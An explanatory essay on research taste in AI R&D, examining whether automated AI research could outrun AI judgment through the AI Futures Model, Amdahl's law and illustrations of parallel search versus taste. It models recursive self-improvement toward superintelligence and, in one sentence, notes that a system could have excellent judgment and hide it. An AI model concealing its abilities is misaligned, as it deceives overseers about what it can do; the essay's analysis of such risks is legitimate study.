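# Research taste and whether automated AI research can outrun AI judgment

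## What research taste is and why it might tie research automation to judgment

Research taste is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Scientists in many fields use the phrase, but taste matters particularly in artificial intelligence (AI), because AI companies increasingly use their own systems to build the next ones. Taste may be the hardest part of that work to hand over. The work is called AI R&D, and it includes coming up with ideas, writing code, running experiments, training models and interpreting the results. Research automation means AI systems doing AI R&D. Automation is full when human researchers add nothing, and partial before that.

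Research automation could make AI progress much faster. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, guessed in a debate with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *Human level AIs might build runaway superintelligences by 2032*, that once AI systems match the best human experts at AI R&D, four or five years of progress might fit into one. At that speed, society would want good advice on safety, regulation and when to slow down, some of it from the AI systems themselves. So it matters whether AI systems will get good at AI research before they can give sound advice on anything else.

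One argument for thinking that automated AI research won't outrun AI judgment is that AI systems can't do all of AI research without taste, and taste looks a lot like general judgment. AI systems should therefore become able to do all of AI research at about the same time as they develop good judgment. The main reply is that they may not need much taste, because they can run a huge number of cheap experiments and keep whatever works. Looking at how researchers use taste in an actual project helps clarify this disagreement.

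### One small project, from question to conclusion

Suppose a researcher wants to train small language models faster. A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its loss measures how badly it predicts, so faster training means reaching a given loss in less time. She has a dozen ideas, such as changing the rule that adjusts the model after each batch of text, or cleaning up the data. She chooses to show the model easy documents before hard ones, though she can't yet measure whether this idea is better than the other eleven. Her choice is an example of *problem selection*, the part of research taste that involves deciding which questions or directions are worth pursuing.

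Then she designs a test. She measures how easy each document is by the loss an older model gets on it. She also needs a model small enough to train in an hour, a comparison run that uses the same documents in random order, and a target loss for both runs. A bad choice on any of these would leave her with a result she could not interpret. Making these choices takes *experimental taste*, the part of research taste used within a given problem to choose the next experiment and interpret its result.

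She now has to write the program that scores and sorts the documents, connect it to the training code, fix a crash, start both runs and watch the logs. This work is *implementation*, which means writing and debugging code and running an experiment that someone has already specified. It takes up most of her day, and an AI coding agent could do most of it.

The sorted run reaches the target loss in 10 per cent less time. A careless researcher would write that up, but this one remembers that long documents tend to have a lower average loss because they give a model more context to predict from. Her "easy" documents may simply be the long ones. She repeats both runs with new random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers that make otherwise identical runs differ a little) and adds a run that sorts by length alone. Thinking of the rival explanation and of the run that would test it is experimental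 taste, while changing the line of code that does the sorting is implementation. Sorting by length gives nearly the whole gain, so she concludes that length mattered and difficulty hardly did. Interpreting the result this way is also experimental taste.

She now faces another problem-selection decision, this time with money at stake. She can test the length effect on a model a hundred times larger, at serious cost, or go back to her list.

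If the researcher only wanted a faster run, the cause of the 10 per cent gain didn't matter, and a program that kept every change that cut training time would have kept this one. She needed taste to decide what to try next and whether to expect the gain to survive in a much larger model. Much of the disagreement about research automation is over how much of AI R&D can be settled by measurement, as this gain was, and how much depends on decisions like those.

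Working researchers divide their projects along similar lines. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers for the research institute Epoch AI. They expected writing code, debugging and watching training runs to be easier to automate than choosing research directions and interpreting results. They disagreed about the detailed planning of experiments, which some thought fairly formulaic. People already delegate work at that level, as when a student carries out an adviser's idea. So even within experimental taste, planning the sorted run may be easier to automate than noticing the problem with document length.

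All eight expected automation over the following five years to centre on implementation. Progress there seems to have been faster than most of them thought. Jan Leike, who works on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend) at Anthropic, reported in *Alignment is not solved* that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, went from writing little of the research code to writing almost all of it during 2025. He added that alignment researchers spend only a very small part of their working time on decisions of taste. Owen's interviewees also said that high-level ideas take little time, but they called them crucial to whether a project is productive, so the time a task takes is a poor guide to how much depends on it.

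Implementation and taste are also harder to separate than they appear in the worked project. A reader who replied to Leike pointed out that anyone writing a new codebase makes dozens of small judgment calls, such as what to plot or which patterns look odd enough to flag. If an AI agent plots the average loss and leaves out the breakdown by document length, the researcher may never think of length. "Implementation" and "taste" therefore work better as labels for individual decisions than for people or working hours.

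### Where the term comes from, and its two halves

The phrase "research taste" comes from the way researchers talk about each other. In machine learning, they distinguish taste, an eye for good problems and good ways to attack them, from technical skills such as training models well and handling large computer systems. Some treat taste as a gift, but people who teach research more often describe it as something researchers learn slowly, by making many decisions and seeing how they turn out, while relying on a more experienced mentor's reactions in the meantime.

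When researchers began to ask which parts of their job AI systems could take over, "taste" also came to mean the parts that would be left. In 2024, Owen used plainer categories, such as high-level planning and analysing results. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), listed research taste, creativity and the interpretation of data among the things that improving AI systems requires. Baig, Joren and Benton then used the word to name a benchmark, *TASTE*, a standard test that compares how AI models and experienced researchers judge research proposals.

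Many writers divide taste into strategic taste, or problem selection, which is about which problem to work on, and tactical taste, or experimental taste, which is about how to approach it. In practice, they differ in how fast a researcher finds out that she was wrong. The researcher with the sorted documents learned within a day or two that her explanation was off. She may need a year to learn whether training order was a good subject to work on, and even then she won't know what the other eleven ideas would have given her. People therefore tend to develop good tactical taste earlier.

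Strategic taste is easy to confuse with *strategic judgment*, which here means skill at consequential decisions outside research, such as policy or planning, where outcomes are slow, few and ambiguous. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) uses "strategic judgment" for problem selection, or deciding which research directions matter. The distinction matters because the argument below is about whether skill at choosing research directions brings with it skill at, say, advising a minister.

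### What makes a task hard to verify

A task is hard to verify when nobody can score its result quickly, cheaply and reliably. Such tasks are harder to automate because developers improve AI systems mostly by letting them attempt a task, scoring the attempts and adjusting the system towards the ones that scored well. Developers can also improve a system without such training, by changing it until its work gets better, but they still need to tell good work from bad.

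Four things can make scoring difficult.

- Feedback may be slow. A change to training code proves itself within the hour, but a decision to spend two years on a new kind of model does not.
- Feedback may be noisy, so that luck, bugs or other people's actions explain the outcome as well as the decision does.
- There may be few repetitions. Asked for the least verifiable part of AI R&D, Greenblatt named decisions about very large experiments, where a company only gets a few tries.
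- There may be no agreed measure. A *metric*, a number that scores a result automatically, such as accuracy on held-out data, exists for some tasks and not for others.

Four tasks, from easy to hard, show how these difficulties build up together.

| Task | When feedback comes | How noisy it is | How many tries | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | Minutes to hours | Slightly; a rerun settles most doubts | Thousands | Time to reach a fixed loss |
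| Choosing the next experiment | Hours to days | Moderately; seeds and bugs can mislead | Hundreds | Partial: a metric scores the result, but not what the experiment taught |
| Choosing a research programme | Months to years | Heavily; good execution can rescue a poor choice | A handful in a career | None agreed; experts often differ |
| Advising a government | Years, or never | Very heavily; many other causes are at work | One for each decision | None agreed; people differ about the goals as well |

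The easiest task already exists as a public contest, the nanoGPT speedrun, which Patel brought up. Entrants compete to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, and they may change anything about the model and its training. Greenblatt remarked that partial progress on such tasks is visible, which often isn't true even in mathematics. Someone trying to double the speed of training can tell when she is halfway there.

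Choosing the next experiment is harder, but the choice is much easier to check than anything below it in the table. If a researcher hesitates between two small experiments, she can run both and find out which she should have picked. Doing this often gives her a record of good and bad choices, which is the kind of data developers need for training. By contrast, nobody can run two governments side by side to compare them. Research programmes fall in between, as Patel's example shows. The discovery of scaling laws, the regular way in which language models improve with more computation and data, eventually led to better models, so in principle someone could have scored the decision to look for them. But the score would have come late and required a lot of computing power.

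Carlsmith describes a similar scale based on how people evaluate research. "Number-go-up" domains are at one end, where evaluators check whether a metric improved. Normal science is in the middle, where they ask whether an experiment was well designed and what its result means. These questions are fuzzier, but experts have a good record of reaching agreement on them. Conceptual research, in which he includes philosophy, futurism and some political debate, is at the other end. It has no experiment or proof to check, so people have to rely on thinking about it. He thinks AI capabilities research includes a lot of number-go-up work and some normal science.

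Where there is no metric, developers usually rely on human opinion, which has two weaknesses. First, people may disagree. Anthropic says researchers often differ over which proposal is better, which leaves the right answer unclear, so the TASTE benchmark concentrates on cases where they agree. Second, people may agree and still be wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes "fuzzy tasks" that lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically wrong. Training an AI system on such judgments would teach it the same errors.

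### The argument and its replies

With these terms the argument takes up three premises and a conclusion.

1. Full research automation needs research taste.
2. Research taste is hard to verify, so whatever method produces it in AI systems would also produce other hard-to-verify skills.
3. Research taste carries over to strategic judgment.

Therefore research automation cannot run far ahead of AI systems' strategic judgment.

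Critics have an obvious reply to each premise. They dispute the need for taste by arguing that volume replaces it, because a system that tries enough ideas and keeps the ones that score best will find the good ones without picking them out beforehand. They dispute the second premise by arguing that people can score taste in AI research, since so many of its decisions produce a measurable result within days. They dispute the third by arguing that taste doesn't transfer to other fields, so an excellent judge of experiments may be only average at judging treaties.

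The second and third premises give separate reasons to link research taste to judgment, so the argument can survive if one of them fails. The second is that if developers find a way to teach a skill that nobody can score quickly, they can use it again on law or diplomacy, though somebody would still have to collect the material. The third is that a system with taste would already have some strategic judgment, however it got the taste. A critic who accepts that automation needs taste therefore has to answer both premises, while one who shows that volume replaces taste needs no other objection.

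The first premise also covers only full automation. Partial automation could speed up AI R&D a great deal while people still supply the taste, and the argument puts no limit on that speed-up. Whether the speed-up would stay modest is a separate question that depends on the computing power available for experiments and how much of it good taste saves.

The argument is about what AI systems can do, not whether they would use good judgment honestly and on people's behalf. A system could have excellent judgment and hide it.

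This version of the argument is a reconstruction. No author seems to have published all three premises together with the conclusion. Each part has defenders, but some of them reject another part.

The least controversial claim is that research needs taste. Carlsmith denies that AI capabilities research is just blind iteration until a number goes up. Africa makes a stronger claim about alignment research, that its main bottleneck is now turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which directions matter, rather than execution. He does not expect AI systems to replace human judgment there within 18 months. Greenblatt thinks that current AI systems already do machine-learning research about as well as a mediocre human, but that mediocre research isn't worth much and the systems lack a feel for the details of experiments. Leike is the clearest source for the reply that volume can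 make up for weaker taste. He concedes that research taste could delay automation because nobody knows how to evaluate it reliably, but suggests letting models try many things that a person with better taste would skip, then filtering the findings and having the models replicate the most interesting ones many times.

Carlsmith makes a claim close to the second premise. He observes that trouble with evaluating research would slow work on AI capabilities as well as safety, that the commercial pressure to solve it would be strong, and that a solution for one field may then serve others. But he does not go as far as the argument needs. He warns that companies might put nearly all their effort into automating capabilities research, and that methods for fuzzier fields could then come too late to be of much use. Greenblatt disputes the premise because he regards AI R&D as fairly verifiable. In his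 view, developers can build many small research tasks with automatic scores, train on them, and expect most of the skill to transfer to real research.

The third premise also concerns transfer, but the same people divide differently over it. Greenblatt expects skills to spread to almost every kind of cognitive work, though with some fields well behind others. *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* makes a similarly hopeful case that truth-seeking will generalise to much harder tasks, so long as the AI systems are not badly misaligned to begin with. Patel is sceptical. He said that a very bright graduate put in charge of negotiating with Iran would not know what to do, and he doubts that training on verifiable tasks would teach an AI system to persuade a president or run Google. Greenblatt answered that a quick learner with time to prepare would do rather well,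 and the two agreed on little more than that experience will settle the question.

Some writers who want AI systems to have good judgment plan for research automation to outrun it. In Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026), Greenblatt asks what AI systems would need before people could safely hand over the management of AI risks to them. He lists the ability to automate AI R&D and, as further requirements, good strategic decisions in uncertain domains with poor feedback, and wisdom more generally. He thinks companies may neglect the latter two by default, and wants researchers to work on bringing them forward. The essay also contains a reason to expect research automation and judgment to be linked. To handle matters on which there is little data, an AI system may need to learn from few examples as efficiently as the best human experts. Greenblatt doubts that a large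 acceleration of AI R&D requires this kind of learning, but allows that full automation might. If it does, fully automating research would require an ability that strategic judgment also draws on.

This worry predates current AI systems. In the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* (Dai, 2019), Wei Dai and a commenter discussed whether AI would advance technology faster than philosophy, which is even harder to verify than policy. Dai thought this likely enough to be dangerous, because experiments and real-world results correct mistakes in technology, and philosophy has no comparable check. The commenter expected a smaller gap. If powerful AI came soon, they argued, developers would probably have made it in roughly the way that evolution and upbringing make people, so it would end up with a similar mix of abilities. Dai granted that AI systems might acquire philosophical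 ability, since people did so for reasons nobody understands, but he thought it risky to count on that.

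## Why faster coding alone does not automate AI research

Even if AI coding agents could write code almost instantly, a shortage of computing power could still slow AI research. Researchers must run their code to learn from it, and a company has limited *experiment compute*, the computing power available for running experiments, as distinct from the computing power that AI systems use to think. Progress would then depend on how much that hardware can run and which experiments the company chooses. Choosing them takes research taste, which is the main support for the argument's first premise, that full research automation needs such taste.

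### What free code is worth

Suppose one experiment takes a researcher ten days. She spends seven of them writing and debugging code and three waiting for the runs to finish. A coding agent that works ten times as fast cuts the seven days to 0.7, so she gets her result in 3.7 days, 2.7 times as fast as before. Even an agent that codes instantly leaves the three days of runs, so no coding agent can make the project go more than about 3.3 times as fast. In practice she would overlap her experiments, but then the queue for the hardware sets the limit.

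Under Amdahl's law, if a fraction f of the work takes no time, the whole project goes 1/(1 − f) times as fast. Automating coding can therefore at most double the speed of a project that is half coding, and make one that is 90 per cent coding ten times as fast. Thomas Kwa applied the rule to the labour in AI R&D in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note for METR, which measures what AI systems can do on their own. He guessed that f was between 0.25 and 0.5 in January 2026, which would mean that AI systems were making research labour 1.3 to 2 times as productive. The share of code that AI systems write is a poor guide to f, because people ask for a lot of code that they would not have written themselves.

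If the researcher then learns to pick experiments that each bring twice as much progress, she moves twice as fast, or 6.7 times as fast as before she had the agent, even though she still waits three days for every result on the same hardware. Picking still better experiments would speed her up further. *TastyBench*, an attempt to measure taste in language models, describes taste as a multiplier on compute efficiency, since a model with good taste would learn more from the same computing power.

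### Three stages in the AI Futures Model

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), a simulation with 33 adjustable parameters, builds this reasoning into a forecast. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and their co-authors say that data support only some of the parameter values and that the rest are intuitive guesses.

In the first stage, AI systems take over coding. The stage ends with the *Automated Coder*, an AI system that can replace a company's entire coding staff. A system meets this definition if a present-day company with no human coders, able to spend 5 per cent of its computing power on running the system, would go as fast as one with human coders and no AI. The estimate of when this will happen extends METR's measurements of time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system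 can complete with a given reliability.

In the second stage, AI systems acquire research taste. The stage ends with the *Superhuman AI Researcher*, which, despite its name, only has to match the taste of the best human researcher. A company using it would choose experiments as well as if all its researchers were as good as the best one, so this milestone is full research automation. The length of the stage depends on how much automated coding speeds up research, how good the AI systems' taste is when the Automated Coder arrives, and how quickly that taste improves.

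With Kokotajlo's settings, AI systems already have the taste of a median researcher at an AI company by the time they make coding about ten times as fast. In December 2025, his own median forecasts were 2030 for the Automated Coder and 2031 for the Superhuman AI Researcher, so he expected taste to delay full automation by about a year.

In the third stage, AI systems improve themselves without human researchers. One milestone is the *Superintelligent AI Researcher*, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. Another is the *Top-human-Expert-Dominating AI*, which is at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company, it could automate 95 per cent of remote jobs in the United States. Superintelligence goes further, exceeding the best humans by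 a wide margin at nearly everything.

An AI system that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would presumably have good strategic judgment too, but the model doesn't explain how AI systems would acquire it. Its authors choose how far beyond the best human researcher an AI system must get before it reaches expert level in other fields, and they call this conversion very rough. Because the gap between automated research and general expertise is an input to the model, its forecasts are not evidence of how wide the gap will be.

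### Taste as value per experiment

Kwa set out the model's equations in a comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the forum version of the announcement. The central one is a product:

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Throughput is how much experimenting a company does with its coding labour and experiment compute. Taste is the value it gets from each experiment.

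Coding labour and compute both bring diminishing returns. A hundred times as much parallel coding labour counts as only about ten times as much, and doubling the experiment compute raises its contribution by a factor of about 1.6. Neither can fully replace the other, so there is a limit to how much even unlimited coding labour would speed up research. That limit is very uncertain, with a 90 per cent interval from 2 times to about 200 times. Near the bottom of that range, the 3.3 in the worked example is generous, and taste becomes the main source of speed almost immediately. Near the top, coding agents alone could transform AI research well before anyone automated taste, although the remaining human researchers would still choose the experiments.

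Doubling research taste doubles research effort. A company with unlimited coding labour would need about 2.9 times as much hardware to get the same gain.

The model therefore needs an estimate of how much research taste varies between people. Lifland's median estimate was that the best researchers, those at the 99.9th percentile, get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment they select as median researchers do. With the model's default values, a lab of median researchers would need about 7.5 times as much experiment compute to keep up with a lab of the best ones.

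The 3.7 is an estimate, and no one has tested it by giving researchers the same hardware and comparing their results. The people who made it had already needed an estimate of this kind for *AI 2027*. They also used a survey with 12 answers to check whether each step up the human range brings about the same proportional gain, though they advise readers to take the survey with a huge grain of salt. The gain per standard deviation was nearly the same between the 90th percentile and the top as between the median and the top, with a ratio between them of 1.01 if respondents had a group of 1,000 researchers in mind and 0.95 for a group of 100.

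The model extends this pattern past the best humans. If 3.1 standard deviations multiply taste by 3.7, then each one multiplies it by about 1.5, and 9.3 standard deviations multiply it by 3.7³, or about 50.

| Position | Standard deviations above the median researcher | Value per experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Median researcher | 0 | 1 |
| Roughly the best sixth of researchers | 1 | 1.5 |
| Best researcher in a thousand | 3.1 | 3.7 |
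| Twice as far from the median | 6.2 | 14 |
| Three times as far, the Superintelligent AI Researcher | 9.3 | 50 |

Each tenfold increase in *effective compute*, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, moves AI systems up this scale by a fixed number of standard deviations. This rate is an estimate based on how quickly AI systems had moved through the human range on other measures. AI systems replace the researchers whose taste they exceed, and the company's taste is the average over everyone who remains. That average hardly moves while AI systems are replacing only the weakest researchers. Once their taste is better than every researcher's, the average rises as fast as they improve.

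### The taste-only singularity

After full automation, better taste leads to better AI systems, which have better taste. If this loop sped up by itself, with no extra computing power and no further gains in coding, the result would be a *taste-only singularity*. Whether this happens depends on whether taste improves faster, as AI software gets more efficient, than new ideas become harder to find. As ideas become harder to find, each further improvement takes more research effort.

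With the authors' median values, taste doubles each time software becomes about 16 times as efficient. But ideas also become harder to find, so the next 16-fold gain takes about 2.4 times as much research effort. Doubled taste supplies only twice the effort, so each doubling of taste takes about 1.2 times (2.4/2) as long as the one before. In the median case, taste alone would therefore not produce a runaway.

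Let m be the number of times taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute, and β the number of times the required research effort doubles for each doubling of software efficiency. Each doubling of taste then takes 2^(β/m − 1) times as long as the one before, so the doublings speed up when m is greater than β. The median values, 0.248 for m and 0.315 for β, do not meet this condition. "Singularity" refers to what the formula gives if the speed-up continued forever. If each doubling took half as long as the last, infinitely many doublings would fit into twice the length of the first. Real AI systems would reach physical limits before that, and the model includes those limits.

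The simulations vary widely around the median. In 38 per cent of them, successive doublings get faster, and in 17 per cent they speed up at least as sharply as they did in the *AI 2027* model. Progress can also be quick without a taste-only singularity, because in the full simulation experiment compute keeps growing and coding still improves a little. Kwa reported that the median simulation takes five years to go from the Automated Coder to superintelligence. Lifland's own median for that stretch was two years and Kokotajlo's was one and a half, both shorter than their model's.

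*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, also examines whether feedback would outpace diminishing returns, but without estimating taste. It compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast research effort has grown, measuring effort by the number of human researchers. Software has probably improved faster, which suggests that feedback would outpace diminishing returns. But experiment compute grew during the same years, so counting only researchers may credit them with progress that came partly from hardware. If so, the comparison is weaker evidence for runaway progress on fixed hardware than it appears.

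### What changed in 2026

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) revised the model's taste parameters. Lifland raised his ratio between the best and the median researcher from 3.7 to 4, and the rate at which AI taste improves (the "taste slope") from 2.1 to 2.3. He cited early results from a forthcoming evaluation by P-Zero Research, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts on tasks with checkable answers. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, chose 4.35 and 2.69. Kokotajlo kept his values of 4 and 3.

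These small differences matter because the median case was already close to the threshold. Holding Lifland's other December values fixed, his new numbers would make each taste doubling take about 7 per cent longer than the last, down from 20 per cent. Kokotajlo's numbers would make each one about 11 per cent shorter than the last. The co-authors agree on nearly everything about the model's structure, but their different estimates of one slope lead them to disagree about whether taste doublings can keep getting faster.

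Another revision had the opposite effect, making very fast progress less likely. In the original version, a better training method improved AI systems as soon as someone discovered it. The revised version simulates the training run that has to happen first.

They also changed how they estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive, giving most weight to *coding uplift*, the factor by which AI assistance speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2 and expected the Automated Coder to arrive when it reaches about 20. He estimated that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles every five months. For that part to grow from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

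Halstead added that if AI systems are closer to human taste than the authors had guessed, they are probably closer to human coding ability as well. He also found it plausible that AI systems' "epistemics and alignment" ("epistemics" means roughly how soundly they reason) will be what delays the Automated Coder. If those improve more slowly than technical skill, coding uplift may slow down too. This goes further than the first premise, because poor judgment could then hold up even the coding stage.

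In November, the AI Futures Project published another update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought shorter forecasts were right but disagreed with the group, putting the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

### Objections to the model

The least secure part of the model is its treatment of taste in AI systems far better than any human. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether a researcher nine standard deviations above the median would find ideas 50 times as good. Nobody that far above the median would be expected among all the people who have ever lived. The modelers replied that taste in the model grows more slowly than this as it nears a ceiling, and that steady multiplication is a good approximation around the human range. Their survey gives the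 second claim a little support, but its 12 respondents could only compare human researchers. Any forecast of what happens after full automation depends on the extrapolated figure of 50, though the argument that taste is needed at all only requires that some people choose experiments better than others.

Kwa also doubted that averaging everyone's taste describes a real laboratory, where a few leaders decide what most people work on. In the model, the average human taste is about 1.1, so replacing everyone with an AI system at the top human level multiplies the company's taste by about 3.4. If the leaders' choices already lift the whole laboratory to 2.5, the multiplier is only about 1.5. An AI system with median taste would then add very little, because the people it replaced weren't choosing the directions anyway. The authors agreed that the model shouldn't use the average and said they had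 run out of time to change it. They said a faithful version would have to track how much experiment compute each person and each AI system controls. They also leave out the possibility that people and AI systems choose better together than either does alone.

Lifland raised the possibility that a company with enormous amounts of AI labour could turn to research that depends more on thinking and less on experiments, and so needs less compute. The model doesn't include this shift, which was one of his two main reasons for expecting faster progress than the simulations show. He raised the chance of reaching superintelligence within a year of the Automated Coder from 26 to 30 per cent, and within three years from 43 to 60 per cent, though he attributed much of the second change to the automation of chip-making and of the wider economy. Kwa made a more modest suggestion, that very good AI researchers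 might design experiments that use less compute. He wasn't sure that this differed from having better taste, and it probably doesn't, because a researcher with good experimental taste finds ways to test ideas with little compute. A shift to research that needs less compute would weaken the bottleneck, but researchers would still need to choose well unless volume can replace taste.

Another reader of the forum post objected to treating taste as a general ability that rises with effective compute. He argued that people and AI systems build taste by seeing how experiments turn out, directly or through textbooks and colleagues, and that this taste goes out of date as research moves into unfamiliar territory. If he is right, a shortage of experiment compute limits both what a company finds out this year and how well its AI systems will choose experiments next year.

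METR's simpler model is the most direct challenge to treating taste as a separate stage. It has eight parameters, none of them for taste. Kwa regards early research taste as continuous with the planning that coding already involves, and he ignores taste beyond that. His median forecast is that AI systems will automate more than 99 per cent of AI R&D in 2032, and he expects 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. Anyone who thinks taste will stop automation for decades has to explain why a model without it gives forecasts so close to those of the more elaborate one.

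The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kwa assumes that the automated share of the work keeps rising along a smooth curve. If choosing experiments were much harder to automate than everything else, his model would not reflect this. His equations also show that extra labour achieves little on fixed hardware. With 99 per cent of the tasks automated, people can put 100 times as much effort into each remaining task, yet for his range of values research goes only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast. Most of the rest of his increase comes from growing compute and from automating more of the last 1 per cent. By design, the automated share approaches 100 per cent without ever reaching it, so people always do some of the work. Kwa does not say which tasks those would be, but Owen's interviewees would expect them to include choosing research directions.

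## How many trials good taste is worth

*Parallel search* means trying many ideas at once and keeping the ones that score best. How far it can replace taste depends on how many extra trials it takes to make up for choosing badly. If every trial uses the same amount of experiment compute, we can express this as a *compute multiplier*, which is how many times less experiment compute one researcher needs than another to reach the same result. The four calculations below are illustrations with round numbers, not measurements of real researchers or AI systems. They show why the multiplier can be small enough to ignore in one project and too large to overcome with extra trials in another.

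### Illustration 1: ideas that either work or fail

Suppose 10 per cent of a good chooser's ideas work and 1 per cent of a poor chooser's. If each idea works with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in N trials is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, the good chooser needs 22 trials and the poor one needs 230. In this example, a lab could make up for poor taste with about ten times as much compute.

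In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) calculates how many trials are worth paying for in a case much like the poor chooser's. Each trial costs $1,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of success, and one success brings in $25,000 a year until year 25. If all the trials must run in the first year, the most profitable number is 108, which still leaves a one-in-three chance that none succeeds. The expected profit is 32 per cent of the most that anyone could earn from the project. With a 20 per cent chance per trial, the figure is 93 per cent. So a poor chooser can still profit by running many trials, but loses most of the project's potential value to the cost of failed trials and the chance that they all fail.

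### Illustration 2: the best of many ideas

Many ideas in AI research work, but some bring much larger gains than others. If the quality of ideas follows a normal distribution and a lab keeps the best of N, the expected quality of that idea is about 1.5 standard deviations above the average when N is 10, 2.5 when it is 100 and 3.2 when it is 1,000. There is no simple exact formula for these values, but *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives a close approximation, (0.2069 ln ln N + 0.942)⁴.

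Each tenfold increase in trials therefore adds less to the expected best result than the one before. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, computed that result as 3.85 standard deviations above the mean for 10,000 trials and 4.86 for a million, so at that scale it takes a hundred times as many trials to gain one standard deviation. They also warn against the common approximation √(2 ln N), which overstates the benefit of more trials. For 50 trials it gives 2.80, while the true figure is 2.25.

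Now compare an ordinary chooser with one whose ideas are better by one standard deviation on average.

| Trials each runs | Best idea, ordinary chooser | Best idea, better chooser | Trials the ordinary chooser needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.5 | about 110 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.5 | about 2,600 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 4.2 | about 50,000 |

The compute multiplier rises from 11 to 26 and then to about 50. If ideas are distributed like this, running more trials becomes a worse substitute for taste as a lab's search grows.

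A lead of one standard deviation sounds enormous, but it takes only moderately good hunches. If someone's hunches correlate at 0.5 with the true quality of ideas, and she runs only the most promising idea in every twenty, the ideas she runs will be about one standard deviation better than average. An AI system that can think of twenty ideas for far less than the cost of one experiment could do the same, provided its hunches were that good. (These are standard deviations among ideas. The AI Futures Model uses standard deviations among researchers, so its figures don't convert into these.)

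Real payoffs are often much more uneven than a bell curve. Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations account for between 48 and 93 per cent of total profits. He simulated dartboards with 100 possible payoffs each, where one standard deviation of luck multiplies the payoff by ten. The payoffs averaged $7,032, and the best payoff on each board averaged $334,532. Payoffs this uneven make many more throws worthwhile, but they also make good aim more valuable. One standard deviation of better aim would also multiply the payoff by ten, so matching it would still take about as many throws as in the table. At $6,000 a throw, a player with perfect aim would stop after 22 throws, while one throwing at random did best with about 50.

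Blind trials also waste effort by repeating each other. In 100 random throws at the dartboards, about 36 hit a payoff that an earlier throw had already hit. Scherer warns that the waste grows when a single organisation favours the same broad approaches in all its trials. That could be a serious problem for a thousand copies of one AI system, which may well think of the same ideas.

### Illustration 3: a metric that is only partly right

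So far, this section has assumed that the lab knows which idea is best. In practice, the lab keeps the idea that scores best on a metric that only approximates what it cares about. In the project with the sorted documents, the metric was a small model's training time, a proxy for the gain the researcher hoped to see in a model a hundred times larger.

If measured and true quality are both normally distributed and have correlation ρ, the expected true quality of the top-scoring idea is ρ times what a perfect metric would give. With a correlation of 0.5, the winner of 1,000 trials is on average about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in true quality, hardly better than the 1.5 expected from 10 trials with a perfect metric. Even a million trials give only 2.4. The winner is also very unlikely to be the best idea in the pool. As *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* explains, unless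 the correlation is perfect, the chance that the top scorer on one measure is also top on another falls towards 1/N as N grows.

Improving the metric can help far more than running more trials. Raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.6 helps a search of 1,000 ideas as much as running more than 11,000 trials with the old metric. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) found the same pattern in a model of drug development, which calculated how many of the candidates that pass a test are truly good when good candidates are rare. Over much of the range examined, raising the test's correlation with the eventual outcome by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many candidates. When the correlation was very low, even testing thousands of times as many hardly helped.

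Scannell and Bosley wanted to explain why drug research became less productive while its tools improved. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold, and automated screening later made testing them ten times cheaper. Yet between 1950 and 2010, the inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug rose nearly a hundredfold. They suggest that good tests lead to good treatments, which give companies little reason to keep working on those diseases and leave them with the diseases whose tests predict poorly. This is a hypothesis, and they did not measure whether the tests became less predictive. AI research could go the same way if researchers first use up the improvements that small experiments predict well.

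Some weak metrics are easy to repair. If the correlation is only 0.5 because results vary randomly from run to run, the lab could spend its 1,000 runs testing 100 ideas ten times each, which would raise the winner's expected quality from 1.6 to about 2.2. Leike suggests that models replicate their most interesting findings many times, which would help in this case. But if the metric measures the wrong thing, such as a gain that disappears in larger models, repeating the runs only makes the lab more confident in the wrong answer.

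### Illustration 4: several right choices in a row

Suppose a new training method needs three changes, and training doesn't improve until all three are right. A researcher with a 10 per cent chance of getting each one right needs 1,000 attempts on average. If the lab can score each change separately, she needs about 10 attempts for each, or 30 in all.

Better taste helps much more when the lab scores only the final result. Doubling the chance of a good choice at each step from 10 to 20 per cent then cuts the search from 1,000 attempts to 125, compared with a cut from 30 to 15 when the lab scores every step. Intermediate scores can therefore substitute for taste, and engineers sometimes design products to make such scores possible. Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke (1999), in *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives*, showed that a modular design can radically cut the cost of testing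 compared with one whose parts all depend on each other.

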